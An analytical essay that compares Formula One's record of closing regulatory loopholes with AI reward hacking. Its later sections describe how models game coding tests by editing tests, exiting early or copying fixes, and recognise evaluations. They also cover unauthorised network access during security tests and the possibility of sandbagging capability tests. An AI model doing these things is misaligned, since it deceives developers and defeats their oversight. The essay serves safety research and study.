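The number of teams that have built a device probably matters more than the year. The double diffuser had spread to the whole grid, while only Ferrari had the full exhaust wing in 2026 and only Mercedes was running the diffuser wedges. Under the 2022 rules, too few teams would vote to ban the front-wing and floor-edge designs, so these lasted until the 2026 rewrite, longer than the legal designs in the table.

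The 2026 figures are also biased towards fast closures, because a loophole from this season that is still open has no closure time and can't appear in the comparison. The rotating rear wings that the FIA has cleared might turn out to be a long-lasting loophole. The FIA can evidently act against one or two teams faster than it did in 2009, but there is little sign that it can do the same against most of the grid.

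### Tests and wording

Changes to the wing tests have tended to fail quickly. When the test load was doubled in 2010, Red Bull's front wing passed without modification, and in 2025 the first two limits on the rear-wing gap lasted one race each. The 2027 rules revise the flexibility tests again, according to *IA reveals full 2027 rules, drivers welcome progress* (2026).

The hot compression test may not have lasted either. F1VILÁG's *Véget érhet a Mercedes kettős égésterének története* (2026) relays Italian press reports that a sensor will measure each engine's compression ratio in real time from 2027. The FIA has not confirmed this. The reports also say that Mercedes and Red Bull both use a divided combustion chamber, and that inspectors had to let the hot cylinder head cool before they could measure it. If so, the June test did not close the loophole, and the table should show a full season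 instead of 12 weeks. This is weak evidence, because it conflicts with earlier descriptions of the test, in which technicians removed the heads before heating the engine.

Changes to a rule's wording have a better record than changes to tests. Nobody is known to have found a way around the 2011 rule that required a continuous line across the floor, or the ban on dual-axis steering. The exhaust position set in 2014 kept gas away from the diffuser until the FIA made room behind the pipe in 2026. But the 2012 exhaust rule failed in its first season because it set the pipe's position without stopping the gas from bending. The second fuel-flow meter, a change to a test, lasted six seasons with no reported evasion.

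What the inspector measures seems to matter more than whether the fix is a new test or a new written rule. Inspectors can check an exhaust's position in the garage because it is the same at 300 kilometres an hour, whereas the load on a wing changes with speed. The fuel meter took readings at random times, which gave engineers no pattern to work around. Changing a test is at least quicker than making every team move its exhaust.

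### Who noticed first

Rivals raised eight of the 14 cases, and in three others, the team that built the device told the FIA about it. The FIA raised the remaining three itself. Two of those concerned engine settings, where its staff could read data that rivals could not.

These counts rely on the public record of who first raised each case. The FIA may have known earlier about some devices, such as the 2026 Mercedes engine.

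Rivals have a strong reason to look for loopholes, because they lose races while one stays open, but they complain only when it suits them. Alderson reports in *FIA forces Mercedes to change diffuser after Ferrari complaint* (2026) that Red Bull joined Ferrari in challenging the Mercedes diffuser, although Red Bull was exploiting the sidepod rules that summer. A trick that most teams share may therefore attract no complaint.

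### What economists have found

If closing loopholes makes the championship more even, rule changes should have a visible effect on the results. In *Rule Changes and Competitive Balance in Formula One Motor Racing*, Mastromarco and Runkel (2004) built the first economic model of this effect and tested it on the seasons from 1950 to 2003. They published a later version as a journal article in 2009.

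In their model, two teams compete for points. Team i has ability aᵢ and spends effort eᵢ, and r measures how far effort decides the outcome instead of chance. Team 1's share of the points is

p₁ = (a₁e₁)ʳ / [(a₁e₁)ʳ + (a₂e₂)ʳ]

In the model, both teams spend the same amount, so spending gives neither an advantage. If team 1 is twice as able and r is 1, it takes 67 per cent of the points. A rule change adds the same cost to each unit of both teams' useful work, which raises the more efficient team's costs by a larger percentage. If the unit costs rise from 1 and 2 to 2 and 3, team 1's advantage shrinks from 2 to 1.5 and its share falls to 60 per cent. Both cars also get slower. The FIA, which the model treats as maximising television income, changes the rules when viewers will value the closer contest more than the lost speed. The better team then adapts sooner, the gap reopens, and the FIA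 acts again, in what the paper calls a "cat-and-mouse game".

The data fit the first half of this fairly well. Mastromarco and Runkel measured imbalance by the standard deviation of the teams' points, and found that each one-point increase was associated with 2.8 per cent more rule changes the next season. After 1970, each serious or fatal accident was associated with 22 per cent more.

Their evidence that the changes work is weaker. A 10 per cent increase in non-safety changes was associated with a 5.2 per cent smaller spread of points, but the p-value in their table is 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, although they describe the result as significant at that level. The width of the confidence interval implies a sample of only about a dozen seasons. The study also counts a new engine formula and a minor cockpit dimension as one change each. And since the FIA tends to act after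 unusually lopsided seasons, the next season would often be closer even if the rules stayed the same.

Judde, Booth and Brooks (2013) studied the seasons from 1950 to 2010 in *Second Place Is First of the Losers* and found that rule changes made the championship more uncertain. They found no such effect on individual races or on long-term dominance.

*Ranking-based competitive balance measures in Formula One* (Petróczy and Csató, 2026) compares the starting and finishing orders of all 1,125 races from 1950 to 2024. Its basic measure is the share of driver pairs that finish in the opposite order to the one they started in. With 20 drivers there are 190 pairs, so 38 reversals would score 0.2. Other versions of the measure give more weight to changes near the front. By every version, races have been less competitive in the last two decades than ever before.

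A statistical test found lasting shifts in the trend in 1965, 1981 and 1992. The first matches a change of engine formula, and the second matches limits on ground effect and a new commercial agreement. For 1992, Petróczy and Csató point to falling rates of mechanical failure. Fewer failures also make their measure less reliable for judging the rules, because drivers gain fewer places when the cars ahead of them break down less often.

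Lap times lead to a different conclusion. Autosport's *The truth about F1 rule changes* took each car's fastest lap of every weekend as a percentage of the fastest lap by any car that weekend, then averaged these percentages over each season. Between 1989 and 1993 the second-fastest car was 1.1 per cent behind the fastest, or about a second on a 90-second lap. From 1994 to 1997, after the ban on most electronic aids, the gap was under 0.4 per cent. In 2009 the slowest of the ten teams was only about 1.2 per cent behind the fastest, so that year's famous loophole did not spread the field far.

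Whether new rules bring the teams closer together can depend on the measure, even within one season. Prince, in *The Impact of FIA's 2022 Rule Changes on Competitive Balance*, compared race laps from 2021 and 2022, allowing for differences between drivers and tracks, and estimated that the spread in lap times fell by 8.8 per cent under the new rules. Yet the top three teams' share of the points rose from 69 to 78 per cent, according to The Race's *New rules haven't scrambled the order*. The 2026 rules coincided with a much wider field. *F1's 2026 reset spreads field out to its widest since 2017* puts the qualifying gap between the fastest and slowest teams at 3.63 seconds after three races, against 1.14 in 2025, though part of the increase came from the arrival of a new team, Cadillac.

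Rule changes can alter the competitive order, but they don't reliably make competition closer. None of these studies separates the effect of closing a loophole from the effects of the other changes made with it.

### Failure or invention

Many engineers and followers would object to treating loopholes as a defect. Phillips argues that Formula One "is about innovation, and always has been". He reports that Steve Nielsen, Alpine's managing director, feared the compression vote would set a precedent for changing a rule whenever a team's clever reading of it annoyed the others. Alpine buys Mercedes engines, so Nielsen had an interest in the outcome, but the worry is reasonable. The FIA's Objectives include preserving the engineering challenge, and part of that challenge is working out what the rules allow.

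Rule-makers and beaten rivals reply that loopholes undo limits on speed, which the FIA often sets for safety, and force other teams to pay for copies. The cost cap now limits that spending, but in *F1’s cost cap makes fightbacks more "painful", says FIA*, the FIA accepts that the cap has also slowed the recovery of teams that start a season badly.

The complaint about unfairness is weaker because every team reads the same rules. It is more convincing when the FIA has discouraged one team from pursuing an idea and then accepted a similar one from another, as Renault and Red Bull said it did before 2009.

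Opponents also say that a dominant car drives viewers away, but the research is divided. In the studies that Petróczy and Csató review, about a third of online search interest in the drivers' championship disappears once the title is no longer in doubt, while American television audiences may prefer more predictable races.

Much of the disagreement could be settled by looking at how much work a loophole creates for rival teams. The double diffuser rewarded three teams for spotting a loophole, but the other seven had to redesign their cars. Dual-axis steering rewarded Mercedes for a season, and its rivals had to do very little in response because they knew the ban was coming. Announcing a ban early but delaying its start keeps most of the reward for invention and avoids most of the wasted work. This approach is less suitable if the device is dangerous or decides the championship before the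 ban begins.

### The loopholes nobody found

The counts above leave out loopholes that nobody outside the team ever discovered. Those may have lasted longest, so the true average lifetime is probably longer than the table shows.

The omission also distorts the mix of cases. Suppose rivals or inspectors have a 50 per cent chance each season of spotting a trick in visible bodywork and a 10 per cent chance of spotting one in software. After five seasons they will have found 97 per cent of the bodywork tricks and 41 per cent of the software ones. A list of known cases would make bodywork look like the main problem even if teams had used equal numbers of both.

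Some of the FIA's successes are missing from the record too. When a team asks privately about an idea, is refused and drops it, usually nobody else hears of it. So nobody can tell from the record what share of loopholes the FIA stops, or how many are open now. Even a rival with good information can miss a loophole, as Renault did with McLaren's inerter.

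## What the record suggests for constraining capable AI systems

AI developers face a version of the FIA's problem. They write a goal or test, and a training process searches for behaviour that scores well on it. In reinforcement learning, for example, the system tries many actions, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. Sometimes the system earns the reward without doing what its developers wanted, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking.

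*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Picking the block up and placing it was difficult, so the arm learned to flip it over instead. The bottom face was then one block's height above the table, about where it would have been if the arm had stacked the blocks.

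Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better algorithm can make the problem worse, because it may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss. But the same ingenuity can be welcome. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that astonished expert players and helped it win a game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best. Formula One's followers similarly argue about whether a clever loophole is a defect or an invention.

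Of the writers on AI discussed here, only the security expert Bruce Schneier draws on Formula One. The other comparisons between racing cars and AI systems are untested inferences.

### Finding loopholes at machine speed

Schneier counts Tyrrell's six-wheeled car as a hack, along with tax loopholes and frequent-flyer tricks. In *The Big Idea*, he argues that societies developed their defences against such hacks when only humans were looking for them. Those defences could fail if an AI system found dozens or hundreds of loopholes in the financial rules at once. He told the Ash Center that people update their computers and phones weekly or monthly, while a tax loophole can take years to close.

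Someone could ask an AI system to search the tax code for loopholes. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers*, Schneier worries more about a system that finds a loophole by accident while pursuing another goal, because nobody may notice. He also thinks AI could help rule-makers by searching new rules for weaknesses before they take effect.

Formula One teams already use language models on the rulebook, although the uses they describe are modest. In 2025 Oracle, Red Bull's main sponsor, announced a trial of a program that searches past regulations and rulings and passes the relevant text to a language model. A team has only 30 minutes after the provisional results to lodge a protest. Noble's *Red Bull will now use AI for its F1 protest decisions* gives an example of the research involved. In 2023 Aston Martin got a ten-second penalty overturned by producing the minutes of a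 committee meeting and video of seven similar incidents that had gone unpunished.

By February 2026 Red Bull had an AI agent that covered the technical, sporting and financial rules and could answer questions during a race. Laurent Mekies, the team principal, said it could help the team decide whether to give back a position after a doubtful overtake by researching "the likelihood of us getting away with it or getting punished" (Reuters, *Motor racing-Driven by data, Oracle and Red Bull extend F1 title partnership*, 2026).

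Williams also has a search agent for the rulebook, according to *One team, one system, one AI teammate named Rovo*, which is paid content on Axios. But Harman, a Williams engineer, says in City AM's *Williams turns to AI to squeeze more from F1 cost cap* that the team does not trust AI to make engineering decisions. The business school IMD writes that some teams use generative AI to check compliance or "identify strategic loopholes", though no team appears to have publicly credited a language model with finding a loophole.

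The FIA's simulations are getting faster too. *AI to help design future F1 cars after AWS becomes FIA partner* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud-computing business will help the FIA prepare the 2030 rules. Aerodynamic questions that used to take the FIA months can now take hours. This should help it find gaps in a draft, but it will not speed up the teams' voting.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a model can find loopholes without being asked to. They built 72 simulated sets of rules. Of these, 32 were based on real regulations, on subjects such as airline tickets and drug patents, with the amendments that had closed known loopholes removed. A language model read the rules and the scoring system, then wrote a plan. A second model worked out what the plan would achieve and scored it, and training rewarded the plans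 that scored higher. Whenever a loophole worked, the system patched the rules to close it.

The trained model rediscovered loopholes addressed by 61 per cent of the missing amendments. Three other methods, which searched without retraining the model, did so for 43 to 54 per cent. About 91 per cent of the strategies the trained model found matched a real amendment. In the airline example, a single plan matched nine of the ten amendments. It included "hidden city" ticketing, in which a traveller buys a cheaper ticket to somewhere further away and gets off at the connection.

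The model had probably read about many of these loopholes, since people had documented them for years. That would explain why sampling many plans from the untrained model covered 54 per cent. On the 20 sets of rules that Liu and colleagues placed in invented worlds, sampling covered 61 per cent and training 52. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a model will use loopholes when rewarded for doing so than that training makes it much better at finding new ones. But Liu and colleagues did not test the most capable commercial models, which may be better at finding them.

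### Why a measured goal drifts from the real one

The FIA wants rigid wings, so it measures how far they bend under a test load. This measurement is a proxy for rigidity, and it can become less informative once people try to do well on it. The general idea is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the relationship between a proxy and its goal can fail. The Formula One examples in the table are inferred.

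| Kind | What goes wrong | Formula One example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest score also picks measurement error | A team chooses the best of 20 wings in a noisy wind tunnel, and it is less good on the track |
| Extremal | The proxy stops tracking the goal outside its usual range | A wing is stiff up to the test load and soft above it |
| Causal | The rule-maker's own action breaks the link between proxy and goal | The FIA flattens the points scale, so the championship looks closer although the cars are not |
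| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | A manufacturer runs its engine below full power to qualify for extra upgrades |

Regressional error is unavoidable with an imperfect measure. Suppose a score M is the true value G plus an independent random error, both have an average of zero, and their variances are σ_G² and σ_E². If both follow a bell curve, the expected true value behind a score of M is

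E(G | M) = M σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_E²)

If the true values and the measurement errors vary equally, the winner's real advantage is on average half of what the test showed. Better measurement reduces this overestimate but does little to stop an engineer from designing a wing specifically to pass the test. The four kinds of Goodhart's law often occur together, and Manheim and Garrabrant expect them to matter more for AI because it can optimize a proxy harder.

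*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when the proxy leaves something out. In its example, the designers of a recommendation system care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward the system only for revenue and engagement. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four scores can total at most 100.

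Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and no score can fall below zero. (The starting scores are illustrative.) The total is 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement and lowers the other two, it may reach 5 on all four, for a total of 20, which is the best possible result. But its reward is still rising, so it continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the others are zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

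More generally, if improvements bring diminishing returns and an ignored quality can fall far enough, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually makes people worse off, with no limit on how much. This is true regardless of how the system optimises or which qualities the designers left out.

Changing the objective along the way can prevent this. The designers need to reward whichever qualities currently bring the largest benefit for the resources they use:

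sensitivity of quality i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here U is the total benefit, C is the use of limited resources, and sᵢ is the score for quality i. In the example, the sensitivity equals 1/(2sᵢ), so it starts at 0.25 for revenue and engagement and 0.083 for diversity and well-being. Revenue and engagement are therefore the right targets at first. When all four scores reach 5, the sensitivities are equal, and the designers should stop the system.

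Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates bring steady improvement, but only if the system does not waste resources, changes things slowly enough for people to react, and does not obstruct them when they change its objective. If it may waste resources freely, the safest policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

Formula One meets the condition about speed fairly well, because a team needs weeks or months to build a new floor or gearbox. It meets the condition about obstruction less well, because teams can vote against a change that would take away their advantage. AI developers do not give their models a vote, but a model that can act in the world might interfere with its own reward, which Krakovna and colleagues call reward tampering.

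Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if a system leaves every unmentioned quality unchanged, a suitably chosen reward rises only when people benefit. The FIA's bodywork boxes work a little like this, because they keep engineers out of most of the space the rules do not discuss. The hard part for AI is listing everything the system must leave alone.

### Repairing rewards after an exploit

AI developers often build coding tasks from the history of real software. As *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains, they copy a public project, reset it to a date before someone fixed a bug, and ask the model to fix that bug. The reward depends on hidden tests. If the copy still contains the project's later history, the model can look up the answer. It may also be able to change the tests, write code that recognises particular test inputs, or exit early with a signal that all the tests have passed.

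*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that during early work, models copied existing solutions in both training and evaluation. On one task, a model retrieved the published fix from the project's history. On others, models copied working code from a build folder or a parallel directory. The developers deleted the history and the spare copies, then isolated and restored the test files so that a model's edits could not change its score.

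Removing the answer to a task means nobody has to work out whether a model copied it. This resembles the FIA's decision in 1994 to remove forbidden software from the cars. The FIA also searches draft rules for gaps. Similarly, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a "hack agent" that tries to cheat on training tasks. The developers close the gaps it finds and run it again until it finds no more.

That is a more systematic search than any the FIA has described, but it is limited by the agent's ability. If a set of tasks contains 20 exploits and the agent has a 90 per cent chance of finding each, it will miss two on average. A more capable model may find them later during training.

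*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) looked for tasks whose tests accept wrong answers. An AI attacker based on Sonnet 5.5 found 28 such tasks in a widely used coding benchmark by writing code that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix. Across 134 public sets of results, models' success rates on these tasks were 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks of similar difficulty. The gap appeared for 130 of the 134 models.

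The gap suggests that scores on these tasks overstate what the models can do. It does not prove that the models were cheating deliberately, because a weak test also accepts honest mistakes. Searches for exploits can also raise false alarms. When the attacker could not see the correct fix, 31 per cent of its supposed exploits turned out to be that fix.

Penalties can reduce cheating when developers know what to look for. *Countdown-Code* (2026) took a small language model that had learned to cheat and deducted reward for detected cheating. On two other sets of coding problems, larger penalties cut the cheating rate from 38 to 15 per cent and from 14 to 3 per cent. Removing examples of cheating from the earlier training data worked better, keeping the rate near zero. Both methods require a way to recognise cheating, which developers lack when an exploit is new.

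Liu and colleagues had less success with penalties. Multiplying the negative terms in their scoring system by up to 20 delayed the first loophole, but the model could still find most of them. This is probably because they increased penalties already in the rules, which a loophole often avoids, whereas the penalty in *Countdown-Code* applied to the cheating itself.

They also ran five of their simulations for 100 rounds of patching instead of ten. Scores peaked early, but the model kept finding loopholes to the end. Later plans often used the same trick, reworded to comply with the latest patch, because many patches addressed how a loophole looked instead of how it worked. The FIA's 2010 wing test failed in much the same way, but its 2011 floor rule removed the openings that the double diffuser needed.

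### Stating the purpose as well as the rule

The FIA's General Provisions tell officials to read each rule in light of the championship's stated aims. AI developers have tried something similar. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models explains the reasons behind most of its guidance and includes only a short list of absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec asks models to respect the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter.

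The FIA addresses its purpose clause to the stewards and judges, which leaves the engineers free to look for the narrowest reading, whereas the AI companies address the system that might exploit the rule. If a model really adopts the rule's purpose, it has no reason to look for a loophole. The same approach would work in Formula One only if teams stopped wanting to win at their rivals' expense.

Training a model on text does not guarantee that it adopts what the text says. Models that learn to cheat on coding tasks can go on to misbehave in unrelated ways, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether explanatory documents could prevent this. It first trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, in the hope that the model would not see its own cheating as a sign that it was bad in general. It then trained the model on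 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that the model could earn the reward by cheating. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

This is only indirect evidence about a constitution, because the documents excused cheating, whereas a developer would normally tell a model not to cheat. But it suggests that what a model learns from rewards can outweigh what it has read about them, so a developer who states a purpose still has to fix the reward. Formula One offers little evidence on this point because its purpose clause has not yet been tested.

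### Tests that a model can tell from real use

Just as a wing behaves differently in the garage and on the track because the load is different, an AI model may behave differently in a test because it recognises the test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that it may be more common than the company believes.

Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and never misbehaves on those, but misbehaves on one per cent of all other tasks. Testers will see misbehaviour on only 0.1 per cent of their tests and will underestimate the problem tenfold. Running more tests of the same kind will reduce the random error in their estimate but won't correct the underestimate.

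A model can also make the opposite mistake and take real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that takes more risks when it thinks nothing is real can do harm if it is wrong. The incidents also show that a barrier around an AI system, like one of the FIA's boxes, works only if it is built correctly.

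The FIA's best answer to this kind of problem was a fuel-flow meter that took readings at random moments. The AI equivalent would be to make tests indistinguishable from ordinary work, or to monitor the ordinary work. The FIA also monitors real use by filming wings on the track, though it then has to decide what the footage proves.

### Outside reviewers

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low.

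*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined the August report's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

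The review was fairly lightweight and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. METR had much more access, including to extensive non-public data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

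On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun to receive almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors. The company cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). This addresses one weakness of the earlier arrangement.

SE Gyges (2026) had argued a month earlier, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that such a scheme could not work. Gyges argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. Gyges also objected that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. There is a similar concern in Formula One about people who move between the FIA and the teams.

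The point about authority is harder to answer. The FIA can demand a team's computers, and the stewards can disqualify its car whether or not the team agrees. METR can publish an unfavourable opinion, but it can't stop Anthropic from using or selling a model. METR's reviews have still been more informative than the FIA's settlement with Ferrari in 2020, because readers can see where the reviewers disagreed with the company.

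### Limits on capability

Formula One also limits how hard teams can search for an advantage, through the cost cap and restrictions on aerodynamic testing. Several researchers have proposed limiting optimisation in AI, as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that a limit is necessary because developers can't specify their intentions perfectly, and training never satisfies even the specified objective exactly. With enough optimisation, the gap between what developers intend and what they get could become disastrous, and nobody can tell beforehand how much optimisation that would take.

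But nobody can know where to set the limit without knowing where that point is. The limit may be so low that it forbids useful systems, or so high that it takes effect too late. The FIA can adjust its testing allowances after a bad season because a mistake usually leads to nothing worse than a dull championship.

A limit also needs a measure of capability, which would be a proxy. Suppose AI companies agreed not to release a model that scored above a certain level on a set of tests. A company could train a model to do badly on those tests while keeping most of its other abilities, and the score would reveal little about what the model could do. Even without such training, a score can mislead if the tests mark wrong answers as correct.

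The kind of training matters as well as the score it produces. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same tasks and found substantially more reward hacking in R1-Zero, which had additional reinforcement learning. One pair of models can't settle the matter, but two models with similar scores could differ in how readily they exploit their rewards, and a limit based only on scores would treat them the same. Formula One's limits on testing raised a similar problem, and the FIA had to add rules about what counted as a test.

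### Where the comparison breaks down

Rival teams raised most of the Formula One cases in the record, and the FIA's Nikolas Tombazis says that when a championship is close, "teams tend to focus on each other's cars a lot". An AI model in training has no rival that loses when it cheats. Developers can assign another model to look for cheating, as *MiMo-V2.6* did, but the two models may share blind spots. When Liu and colleagues asked their model to criticise its own plans, it recognised only 37 per cent of the loopholes it had found.

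Evidence is also easier to see in Formula One than in AI. Cameras record every car, and a protest can begin with a picture of a bent wing. Benetton's software was harder to police because inspectors had to infer what it was for, and most of what an AI model does is closer to that case. Formula One's record may therefore make detection look easier than it will be for AI, especially since the record leaves out the tricks that nobody found.

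Penalties also work differently. A racing team can lose points, money and testing time, and it can weigh those losses before it builds a part. Deducting reward during training changes how a model tends to behave, which may be more effective than a fine if the developer has identified the right behaviour. But it does not obviously deter a model that has already finished training. A regulator can deter the company that made the model, but only if it has power over that company.

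A missed loophole in Formula One usually does modest harm. The double diffuser helped decide a championship and cost rival teams money, and the FIA had time to write a better rule. Nearly every fix in the record came after the device had raced. Waiting for a failure before fixing the rules is reasonable when people can recover from the first one, but it would be a poor way to discover that an AI system could do irreversible damage.

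The engineers in Formula One are also no cleverer than the people who regulate them. Some of the FIA's officials came from the teams' design offices, so they can understand an unfamiliar device once they see it. An AI system might eventually find exploits that its developers could not understand even with a full description. The record contains no case like that, so it provides no evidence about which of the FIA's defences would work against such exploits.

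AI developers have a large advantage over the FIA, which can't read an engineer's mind or retrain one who keeps finding loopholes. Developers can record what a model does, run it repeatedly in the same situation, study its internal workings and change its behaviour through further training. They can also examine conduct on a scale that no sports regulator could match. After its security incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, or about two per cent, and a Claude model reviewed those.

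But an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents because it left out a set of tests that turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found that incident only while gathering material to share with METR. Full access is of limited use if investigators do not know where to look, although the prospect of outside review helped here. The wider search also relied on one Claude model to judge the behaviour of others, so it could have missed anything the reviewing model did not recognise as a problem.

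Speed is the other large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that the length of task AI models can complete doubles every four months. It would then grow nearly fivefold during a nine-month Formula One season, and 32-fold over the 20 months or so in which teams raced the double diffuser. Even in the 12 weeks before the FIA introduced its hot compression test, it would grow by about 60 per cent.

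A model that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily better at finding loopholes, and progress may be slower than this. But if models improve at anything like this rate, Schneier is right to worry about rule-makers who work at a human pace. A Formula One team employs much the same engineers in December as it did in March, so when the FIA closes a gap, it knows roughly who will test the new rule. An AI developer that took a season to fix a reward would be applying the fix to a considerably more capable model. In practice, a developer can change a reward within days and doesn't need the model's agreement, so most of the delay is likely to come before anyone notices the exploit.
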